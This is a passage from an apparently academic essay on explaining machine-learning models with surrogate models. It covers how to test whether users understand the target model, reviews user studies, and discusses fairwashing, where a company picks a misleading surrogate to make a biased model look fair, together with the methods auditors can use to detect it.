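How much falsehood is tolerable also depends on the explanation's purpose. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, says that a scientist may get "some modest amount of understanding" of one model from another that explains it, but that understanding the model is often only a means to something else. In medicine, the ultimate aim may be to get patients to accept reliable methods. Boge mentions a conference whose attendees had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot that had a 2% risk but whose workings nobody knew. All but one chose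 the human. A false but reassuring explanation might persuade people to choose the robot, and might save lives, without helping them understand how the robot works.

In law, the aim may be to decide who is responsible. Boge describes a hypothetical hiring system that ranks an applicant called April last, perhaps because she is a Black woman. If an employee learns this from an explanation and rejects her anyway, the employee can be responsible for the decision. A surrogate that reproduced the ranking from applicants' addresses, which can be correlated with race, would leave the employee with no idea why April came last.

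## Testing whether users have grasped the target model

Users can misunderstand the target model even when the surrogate matches it on every patient, because they follow the wrong branch or forget the chart once they leave the clinic. Páez takes the ability to answer what-if questions as the evidence of understanding, so the natural test is to ask users such questions about the target model. But the result depends heavily on which questions the tester asks and how the tester marks the answers. Someone who reads the hospital's two-level tree ("high risk if older with high cholesterol") correctly every time will do well on some kinds of question, but on others will do no better than someone who always gives the same answer.

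### Designing the test

The participants should be intended users of the surrogate. The tester randomly assigns them to two groups, only one of which receives the surrogate. Both groups see the same practice cases and get the same feedback, because people can learn a good deal about a model just by watching its outputs. Participants also bring beliefs that may already let them predict most labels correctly, such as the staff's assumption that all older patients are high risk.

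The first questions test forward simulation. The tester describes a patient, hides the network's label, and asks the participant to predict it. The next questions test counterfactual simulation. In the simpler version, the tester gives the patient's current label and asks whether it would change if the patient stopped smoking. In the harder version, the participant has to find a change that would produce the other label. The harder question is closer to what a patient wants to know, but a guesser's chance of success is no longer 50%. The tester can estimate that chance by making random changes to the same cases and running the target model on the results.

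The questions should use cases that did not appear in the practice round, so that nobody can pass by memorizing answers. New cases are easy to make when a model has many features or numerical ones. The hospital's three yes/no features allow only eight kinds of patient, so the tester might use five for practice and keep three for the test.

Participants should answer some questions with the surrogate in view and others from memory. A doctor can keep a chart on the desk, but a patient deciding at home whether to give up smoking may only remember it.

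The tester marks every answer against the target model. For a what-if question, this means running the target on the changed inputs. Finally, the tester asks participants to state in their own words how the target decides. Asking this earlier could prompt them to look for a rule they had not been using.

### Marking the answers

A person who guesses on 20 two-way questions gets 10 right on average. The probability of getting at least k right is

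P(X ≥ k) = [C(20, k) + C(20, k + 1) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. This comes to 5.8% for k = 14 and 2.1% for k = 15, so a participant needs 15 correct answers to beat guessing at the 5% level. Even then, about four out of 200 guessers will pass.

People who do not know the answer may also do better than a coin by always giving the commoner one. How much better depends on the mix of questions:

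| Questions about the hospital's network | Perfect reader of the two-level tree | Always the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, patients in their usual proportions | 85% | 66% |
| Forward, half high risk and half low risk | 78% | 50% |
| "Would a change in smoking alter the label?", usual proportions | 59% | 59% |
| The same question, half "yes" and half "no" | 50% | 50% |

If the test includes high-risk and low-risk patients in their usual proportions, a participant needs 18 correct answers out of 20 to do significantly better (at the 5% level) than someone who always says "low risk". Even someone who read the tree perfectly would reach that score in only 40% of tests. It is simpler to use equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients and keep the threshold at 15. The tester should report that this mix differs from the hospital's.

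Because the two-level tree leaves out smoking, someone who reads it perfectly will answer "no" to every what-if question about a change in smoking. On 20 such questions, this reader has an 11% chance of getting at least 15 right, compared with 93% on forward questions about the usual mix of patients. A tester who saw only the what-if scores might conclude that the reader could not follow a tree, even though the errors come entirely from the tree's omission of smoking.

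To separate the two kinds of error, the tester can mark each answer twice, once against the target and once against the surrogate. Let f be the share of questions on which the surrogate agrees with the target, and r the share on which the participant reads the surrogate correctly. If misreadings are equally common whether or not the surrogate is right, the expected score against the target is

s = r × f + (1 − r) × (1 − f).

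The second term is needed because someone who misreads a wrong surrogate on a question with two possible answers gets the right answer. A patient who reads the tree correctly 90% of the time will score 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% on representative forward questions. On the smoking questions, the same patient will score 57%, a perfect reader 59%, and someone who reads at random 50%, so the score against the network barely measures how well people read the tree. If a patient gives the tree's answer to all 20 smoking questions but the network's answer to only 12, the builder needs a better tree. A patient who gives the tree's answer to only 12 needs a clearer drawing or better instructions.

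Comparing two surrogates takes more people than one might expect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups' average scores, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of scores within a group. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, an experiment on partly wrong explanations, assumed that σ was 0.173 and recruited about 50 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points. A difference of five points would have required almost 150.

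### Early comparisons of tables, trees and lists

Huysmans and colleagues' *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared four formats: decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features. According to Páez, 51 graduate business students used these formats to solve problems about credit scoring. They were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables, which list combinations of feature values with their outputs, much like the hospital's eight-row table. Páez considers the study of limited use because the formats were extremely simple and all the participants were business students. Tables may also lose their advantage as features are added, since each new yes/no feature can double the number of rows.

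Páez also mentions a study from the same year in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 non-experts to compare trees with rule lists. The participants found trees more understandable, but they were judging the formats, and people can prefer a format without being able to use it.

Bastani and colleagues tested what 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning could work out from two surrogates for the diabetes forest, a 31-node tree and a rule list. The students answered five questions about each surrogate and could skip any they could not answer in a minute or two. One question asked which group of patients a programme to help smokers quit should target. The students did better with the tree, although it was much larger than the list, and a difference of that size would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

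One question required students to notice that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients who take arthritis medication. Just 65% got it right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. Bastani and colleagues note that Lakkaraju and colleagues had identified the same difficulty with ordered lists in 2016, but that study compared ordered lists with decision sets, whose rules people can read in any order, so it is not evidence about trees. Bastani and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared a 15-node tree with a decision set for the program that balances a pole.

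The students had to say what the tree or the list implied, so their scores measure how well they read the surrogate. Bastani and colleagues checked separately whether the correct readings were true of the forest. For a prediction, they generated patients who fitted the description and took the forest's most common label. For a what-if, they changed the feature in question and checked whether the forest's average output rose or fell. They could check four of the five questions. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and the list's answers matched on three, so a student could read the list perfectly and still be wrong about the forest. The smoking question was also poorly worded, because asking how to reduce patients' diabetes risk "according to the decision tree" encourages readers to confuse a change of label with a change in health.

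A later version of the work, Bastani, Bastani and Kim's *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, adds a case study in which three physicians discovered an unexpected causal problem by examining one branch of the tree. Finding an unknown fault is harder than answering a multiple-choice question. But the case study had no comparison group of physicians working without the tree, so it cannot show how much the tree contributed.

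The largest of the earlier studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), did include such a group. It reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups saw a model with either two or eight features, with its weights either shown or hidden, and the fifth had no model. For each of the ten ordinary apartments in the test, all the models gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed.

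Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw no weights at all. A builder who compared only the two displays would have learned that the shorter one was better, but not that showing all eight weights was worse than showing none.

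The test also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the model's prediction than people who could not, even though seeing it could have helped them notice the problem. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note that pointed out unusual apartments, and among them, seeing the weights made essentially no difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

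The model in these experiments was simple, so nobody needed a surrogate for it. But the results are relevant to surrogates because they show that predicting a model and noticing its mistakes are different abilities. A doctor who acts on risk labels needs both. A test for doctors should include patients whom the target model gets wrong, and ask the doctors to predict the model's label and give their own judgment.

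### Trees and weights from view and from memory

Later work has made it doubtful that any one format is best. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) review earlier comparisons between rules and weights in *Rules or Weights?* and find that some favoured rules, others favoured weights, and the result seemed to depend on the task and the data. Their own experiment tested lay people instead of machine learning students, marked their answers against the target model, and had them answer both from memory and with the surrogate in view.

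The target models were two neural networks with six features each. One classified wines as low or high quality from chemical measurements and was correct on 85.0% of test cases. The other classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous from their physical features and was correct on 78.2%. One group of participants saw a decision tree that imitated the network. Another saw a list of weights from a logistic regression. To use the weights, they had to multiply each feature's value by its weight and add up the results, and the sign of the total gave the label. A third group saw the tree on some trials and the weights on others.

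The 340 participants each completed 40 forward trials and then 40 counterfactual ones. (The paper gives a total of 27,600 trials, slightly more than 340 × 80.) Participants could see the surrogate on some trials but not others. They learned the network's answer after each forward trial but not after each counterfactual one. The researchers chose cases so that each label applied to half of them and the surrogate agreed with the network on 90%.

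On the mushroom data, participants who could see the tree correctly predicted the network's label 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for those who could see the weights. The surrogates matched the network's label in about 90% of the cases, so someone who read them perfectly would have scored about 90%. If participants relied only on the surrogate and misread it equally often whether or not it was right, the formula for s implies that they read the tree correctly about 86% of the time and the weights about 70%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree did better because the mushroom data contain more non-linear relationships, which a tree can represent better, and because the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree.

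The tree's advantage depended on users being able to look at it. When they couldn't see it, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. People who had learned the weights did about as well when they couldn't see them, and on wine they scored 72.3% from memory, well above the score of people who had learned the tree.

Interviews from a preliminary study with 24 students help explain this. To use a tree from memory, a person must recall the first feature, its threshold, and which question comes next, and an error at any step can lead to the wrong leaf. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. Students who had seen weights often needed to remember much less. Some forgot the numbers and remembered only which features counted towards which label, then checked whether those features were high or low. A tree may therefore suit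 a doctor with a chart on the desk better than a patient who has to remember it. The trees in the experiment had only two or three levels, so larger ones would probably be even harder to recall.

In the counterfactual trials, participants had to change one feature so that the network's label changed. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. On mushrooms, the difference was not significant. Participants had to choose both a feature and a new value for it, so these figures are not comparable with the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way question.

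The tree probably caused some of the failures on wine. People with a tree tended to move a value just across one of its thresholds. If the network's boundary lies a little further on, the change alters the tree's label but not the network's. Bin Rawshan and colleagues infer from a computer model of their participants that the tree's thresholds were badly placed for this purpose, and in their simulations, larger changes succeeded more often. So a surrogate that agrees with the network on 90% of real wines can be much less reliable on wines altered to fall just past a threshold.

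Other failures had more to do with the participants. Some students in the interviews repeated a change that had worked for an earlier wine. By the computer model's estimate, participants used this shortcut in about 43% of the counterfactual trials with trees, and it had the lowest success rate. The estimate is based on the 340 participants' choices, since nobody asked them how they had reasoned. Marking each change against the tree as well as the network would have shown more directly how many people had misread the tree and how many had followed it to a wrong answer.

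The experiment also had no group that never saw a surrogate. The participants who scored 63.9% without the tree had seen it on other trials, but they had also been learning the network's answers, which could account for some or all of what they knew. Another 300 people failed a screening test on the display and the explanations and did not take part. The scores therefore describe people who had shown they could read the format, and a hospital cannot screen out patients who are unable to read it.

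Bin Rawshan and colleagues built their computer model partly so that designers could try out explanations before testing them on people. It gives a simulated user a limited memory and several reasoning strategies, and chooses among them by weighing accuracy against time. The simulated user's forward scores had a correlation of 0.91 with participants' scores across twelve conditions. The correlation for counterfactual scores was lower, at 0.72. A builder could use such a model to discard poor designs early, but the researchers say that only tests with real users can confirm its predictions.

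### How correct an explanation has to be

In most user studies, the explanations differ in both format and correctness, so it is hard to tell which affects users. Baer and colleagues kept the format fixed and varied only the correctness. They showed 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree wavy lines and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. Every line contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random position, surrounded by random ups and downs of similar size, so people could hardly find it without help.

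A heatmap over the line supposedly showed which part had determined the AI's decision. For one group, it marked the peak or valley correctly. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked area covered the right part. Participants practised on 20 lines, with feedback after each, and then classified 20 new ones without feedback. They saw the heatmap throughout, and at the end they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

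| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Average forward accuracy | Stated the right rule | Stated a wrong rule | Stated no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. It did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, probably because most people were already close to guessing at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data were consistent with both no loss of accuracy and a loss of almost 15 percentage points.

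The averages don't show how unevenly participants did. With fully correct heatmaps, one cluster of participants scored high and another stayed near 50%. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 questions right. Less correct explanations thus reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. A builder should report how many users pass a test as well as their average score, because an average of 70% could come from a surrogate that helps everyone a little or from one that helps some people a lot and others not at all.

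These percentages cannot be used to decide how faithful a surrogate tree has to be. A heatmap that overlaps 85% of the right area is slightly misplaced every time, whereas a tree with 85% fidelity is right about most patients and completely wrong about the rest. The experiment also used no real AI, because the researchers wrote the rule themselves, which let them set the correctness exactly. The heatmaps explained single decisions instead of the whole model. Since every group had a heatmap, the results cannot show whether the worst ones were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

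### Predicting well and stating the wrong rule

Among the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 questions right, a score that a guesser would reach less than 1% of the time. But only 12 of the 23 stated the right rule. Nine stated a wrong one, such as an overall trend in the line, and two stated none.

This is awkward for anyone who treats understanding as performance. Ylikoski accepts any basis for an ability as long as the performance is correct, so he would have to say that all 23 understood the AI equally well, even though nine of them had apparently false beliefs about how it made decisions.

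One reply is that people can understand more than they can put into words. Páez gives the example of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Someone who watches it may understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards in the sky without being able to explain it. Baer and colleagues consider it possible that the nine participants similarly learned to recognise peaks and valleys but described them badly, since an abstract pattern in a line is hard to describe in a sentence or two. The descriptions were also difficult to judge. Two researchers independently classified all 200 and agreed on 173 before they discussed the rest.

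Baer and colleagues also consider that these people may have learned to use the heatmap without correctly understanding the AI's rule. They may have associated certain shapes under the coloured area with certain answers. That would be enough for the 20 test questions, but it might fail on other kinds of questions, such as how to alter a line so that the AI changed its answer. The experiment included no such questions, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

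When a user states a wrong rule, a tester can often use it to choose further questions that show whether the user has misunderstood the model or only described it badly. Suppose a nurse answers 20 representative forward questions about the hospital's network correctly, then says that it labels patients high risk if they are older and either smoke or have high cholesterol. This rule is wrong only about younger smokers with high cholesterol, who make up 6% of patients. A random test of 20 patients has a 29% chance of including none of them, so the nurse could easily have followed the wrong rule and made no mistakes. The tester should ask about a younger smoker with high cholesterol. If the nurse says "high risk", only the description was wrong. If the nurse says "low risk", the nurse has misunderstood the network, and the first test was too narrow to reveal it.

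The finding therefore counts against treating a good forward score as proof of understanding, but not against judging understanding by what people can do. It supports Páez's weaker claim, that performance is evidence of understanding, over Kuorikoski's claim that understanding is the ability to draw correct what-if inferences. A defender of Kuorikoski could reply that the 20 questions tested only a small part of that ability.

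A tester also cannot rely only on whether users state the right rule. With fully correct heatmaps, two of the 14 people who stated it scored below 16. With 85% correct heatmaps, nine of 17 did. Some of these low scorers may have known the rule but been unable to apply it when the heatmap pointed slightly to one side. Others may have received credit for briefly mentioning "peaks" without having grasped the rule.

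The weight given to a user's stated rule should depend on the user's role. A patient who correctly predicts what would change a label can act on that prediction without being able to explain it. A doctor has to tell patients why they are high risk, so one who predicts every label correctly but describes the wrong rule will pass the mistake on to them.

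## How a surrogate can leave users wrongly convinced that they understand

Users who misunderstand a model can feel as sure that they understand it as users who actually do. So if a model is transparent only to someone who has actually understood it, a user's feeling of understanding does not show that it is transparent to them. Páez himself warned in 2019 that simplified models "can provide false assurances of comprehensibility". This can happen when users overrate what they have learned, when a surrogate names the wrong feature by accident, or when a company chooses a misleading surrogate on purpose.

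### Feeling sure

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overrate how well they understand everyday things, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants rated, on a seven-point scale, their understanding of how 48 items work, including a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, such as the names of capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking pasta.

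One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a thing assume they know how the parts work together. A patient who has read the hospital's tree can name age, smoking and cholesterol, and may feel that this is enough. People also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion could grow when people believe that a shallow explanation is a deep one from an authority. A chart with a hospital's name on it could have that effect.

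Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of understanding in people learning about a model. Participants played private lenders who used predictions from a random forest with seven features to judge whether borrowers would default. For each of 16 loan requests, a table showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people took part with a moderator, and 107 took part online on their own.

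The participants repeatedly rated their understanding of the forest from 1 (they could name its features) to 7 (they knew how much each value mattered and how the features interacted). These were the average ratings:

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the forest in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
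| After answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The lower ratings were justified, since the groups answered an average of only 2.85 and 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with about 1.9 from guessing. The online group ended up less confident than it had been before seeing any explanation.

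These results do not show that the explanations caused most of the overconfidence. The online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 without them, and everyone who took the test had seen them. The explanations were also local, so participants had to piece together the whole model themselves. One participant decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then later came across a request that contradicted this. A surrogate tree could have shown that interaction directly. But a tree also looks complete, so its readers may be even less likely to ask what is missing, a possibility Chromik and colleagues did not test.

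A builder can expose this kind of overconfidence by asking users to explain the target model in writing, testing them, and showing them their results. Writing alone may not be enough, since it led 48% of the moderated group to lower their ratings but only 25% of the online group, who spent much less time on it. The test results had a larger effect online, where 67% lowered their ratings after seeing them. Most participants in both groups said the procedure helped them judge their own understanding.

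Testing users' understanding does not help if the tester marks their answers against a surrogate that misrepresents the model. Users who have read the surrogate perfectly will get high marks and become even more confident.

### A feature hidden behind another one

A surrogate can use a smoker's cough in place of smoking, and this kind of substitution can also hide discrimination. Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant from a minority group and accepts everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 belong to the minority, and 190 of them live in the east of the city, along with 30 of the other 800. The surrogate "refuse if the applicant lives in the east" differs from the model's decision for only 40 applicants, so its fidelity is 96%. Applicants who read it will think that they should move house, and will have no reason to suspect discrimination.

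Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that such a surrogate can even have perfect fidelity, and give a condition under which a misleading one must exist. The condition depends on three quantities:

- a = how often the best readable surrogate disagrees with the target when it may use any feature
- r = how often the best model without the forbidden features disagrees with the target, even if nobody can read that model
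- s = the extra disagreement that results from keeping the forbidden features out of a readable surrogate for that second model

If users will tolerate disagreement of at least a + 2r + s, somebody can build a readable surrogate that omits the forbidden features and still seems faithful enough. For example, if a is 1%, r is 2% and s is 1%, the sum is 6%, so users who accept 94% fidelity could be misled.

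Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested how such surrogates affect trust. They surveyed 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions. The students most wanted a model to ignore race and gender, and to consider whether defendants had been in jail before or had failed to appear in court. The researchers built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

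| What students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| A surrogate with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| A surrogate with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| A surrogate with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

The students gave these answers even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. With only about ten students per group, the difference between 70% and 88% is about two people and could easily be chance. The jump from 10% to 70% is much less likely to be chance. The question was about trust, so the experiment does not directly measure how well the students thought they understood the model. But anyone who believed the last surrogate would have wrongly concluded that a defendant's race made no difference.

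An examiner can expose the hidden feature by changing one feature at a time. In the bank's model, changing the group reverses the decision in all 1,000 cases, while changing the address reverses none. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with six other students, who could ask a program for further explanations, including how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. That is encouraging, but six people are too few to show how well the remedy works.

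This check detects only the use of features that somebody thinks of changing. It also finds nothing if the bank's model actually uses the address and never receives the applicant's group, because changing the group then has no effect. The examiner has to compare outcomes between groups to discover that the model still refuses 95% of the minority.

### Making a biased model look fair

Leaving out a feature does not hide its effects. The rule about the east accepts 5% of the minority and 96% of everyone else, so anyone who compares the two rates can still see the discrimination. A company that also wants to hide this difference needs a surrogate whose decisions differ from the model's for carefully chosen people.

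Suppose another bank's model accepts 60% of men and 30% of women, and the bank publishes a surrogate that is wrong about 80 of 1,000 applicants:

| | Men accepted (of 500) | Women accepted (of 500) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's model | 300 | 150 | 30 points |
| Published surrogate | 260 | 190 | 14 points |

The surrogate refuses 40 men whom the model accepts and accepts 40 women whom the model refuses. Its fidelity is 92%, but it shows less than half of the gap in acceptance rates. A surrogate can reduce the gap by at most the sum of its disagreement rates in the two groups, here 8 + 8 = 16 points. It can hide a larger gap when one group is small. If women were 100 of the 1,000 applicants, a surrogate with 95% fidelity could disagree with the model on 50 of them and hide a gap of 50 points.

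Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, introduced that word for promoting the false impression that a company's models are fair. To show how easily a company could do it, they wrote LaundryML, a program that searches for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the target + β × gap between the groups + λ × number of rules.

A higher β puts more weight on looking fair, and a higher λ favours shorter lists. The program returns many lists, and a dishonest company can pick the most convenient one.

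LaundryML was tested on random forests trained on two well-known data sets. One forest predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. LaundryML found a rule list with a gap of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 0.908. The other forest predicted reoffending, with a gap of 17 points between racial groups. The list chosen for it had a gap of 8.0 points but a fidelity of only 0.748, which might make an examiner suspicious.

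Inspecting the surrogate more closely would have reinforced the false impression. The researchers used an auditing program to rank the features by importance, and gender came second in the income forest but last in the rule list meant to explain it.

The method also works on individual complaints. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women whom the income forest had given the unfavourable label. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave her the same label and showed no gap between men and women with similar data.

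*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with four data sets, four types of target model and four measures of unfairness. Its simple linear surrogates (logistic regressions) were less than half as unfair as their targets. Fidelity stayed above 92% for incomes, 96% for a bank's marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit card defaults. The credit card targets had gaps of at most four points, so there was little unfairness to hide and the result is less alarming than it looks. The models of reoffending had gaps of 14 to 31 points, and their surrogates matched them least well. Even so, requiring a surrogate to look fair generally lowered its fidelity only slightly.

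### What an examiner can detect

Aïvodji and colleagues found in 2021 that testing a fairwashed surrogate on people the company did not have in mind when building it usually fails to expose it, because its fidelity and apparent fairness are similar for new people. Waiting for the company to update its model did not reliably help either. One surrogate for predicting incomes agreed with the neural network it was built for on 95% of cases, and with three other types of model on 93% to 95%.

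Comparing fidelity between groups is more promising. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) developed FRAUD-Detect, a detector that measures how much a surrogate's fidelity differs between groups. They report that the difference was significantly larger for deliberately fairwashed surrogates than for honest ones, and that the detector still worked against an opponent who knew about it and tried to evade it.

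The bank's surrogate agrees with the model on 92% of men and 92% of women, so comparing agreement rates would show no difference between men and women. An examiner has to look at the direction of the errors, because all 40 errors about men make the model look harsher than it is, and all 40 about women make it look more generous. Examiners also have to know which group each person belongs to, and can miss a gap within a group, such as between older and younger women. A large difference between groups does not prove dishonesty, since a surrogate built honestly may also fit a small group badly.

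Another approach is to compare several surrogates. An examiner who had seen all three of Lakkaraju and Bastani's surrogates would have had reason to query the model about race, because race appeared in one of them. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of unfairness among surrogates that reach a given fidelity. A wide range means that a company could easily pick a surrogate that looks fair. In their tests, the range was wider for incomes than for reoffending, where fairwashing had also been harder. But the range can't show whether a particular company picked a surrogate for that reason, and if a company supplies all the surrogates, they may all omit the same feature.

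The examiner should therefore also choose the test inputs. The first bank could get a fidelity of 100% for its surrogate by leaving 40 people out of the test: the 10 minority applicants who live elsewhere and the 30 other applicants who live in the east. Only the decisions about those 40 people show whether the model uses the group or the address, so an examiner should look for more applicants like them.

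Even an auditor who chooses every input depends on the company for the outputs. A company that recognises an audit could answer with a fairer model than the one it uses on customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, within its formal model of an audit, that an auditor cannot detect fairwashing without an external reference. It proposes checking the company's answers against a second, trusted source of data. How much fairwashing this detects depends on how well the auditor can judge whether the two sources are consistent and on how many cases the auditor can check. For a bank, one such source might be the decision letters that applicants have kept.

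### Whether the concept is at fault

Páez could reply that all these cases are failures to achieve transparency, so they do not count against his account of what transparency is or show that surrogates are useless. In 2019 he already required surrogates to be as faithful as possible to the original model and "absolutely transparent about their limitations", which rules out fairwashing.

This reply successfully defends the definition. A law student who trusts the bail model because the surrogate omits race has not recognised the model's main features, so on Páez's account the model is not transparent to that student. The reply is less successful in defending his two conditions for a toy surrogate model, reasonable fidelity and user studies. The most misleading bail surrogate had a fidelity of 98.2%, and it could also pass a user study with questions only about ordinary defendants. It would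 fail a study in which users predicted what would happen to a defendant of another race and researchers checked their answers against the model.

Páez's reply also depends on there being a ground truth, which he denies. Without one, he could not say what is wrong with the surrogate that omits race.

Babic and Cohen, whose work the online law journal Jotwell reviewed, see a problem deeper than bad practice. They call after-the-fact explanations of AI "insincere" because such explanations give plausible reasons for a decision with no guarantee that these are the actual ones. That criticism is fair when nobody has checked the surrogate. However, querying the original model can provide much of the missing assurance for claims about how its outputs depend on its inputs, as long as the person asking gets honest answers.

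A company may benefit when users don't question an explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists what a company might gain by choosing among conflicting explanations, including hiding unfairness, avoiding blame and keeping away unwanted applicants. In one of its examples, a bank that favours a demographic group tells a rejected applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan, but not that belonging to the favoured group would also have done so. The statement about income may be true, so checking it would not expose the bank. The applicant still loses the chance to contest the decision, because the explanation gives no sign of the favouritism.

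The law offers some protection. Aïvodji and colleagues complained in 2019 that European rules did not precisely define a valid explanation, which left dishonest companies a loophole. The Court of Justice has since narrowed it by requiring companies to describe the procedure they actually applied, which a fairwashed surrogate does not do. But a rejected applicant usually sees only one decision and one explanation, and cannot compare groups or run the model on other people's data. Unless a court, regulator or independent auditor can make these checks, the applicant must trust the company's claim that the surrogate accurately represents the model.
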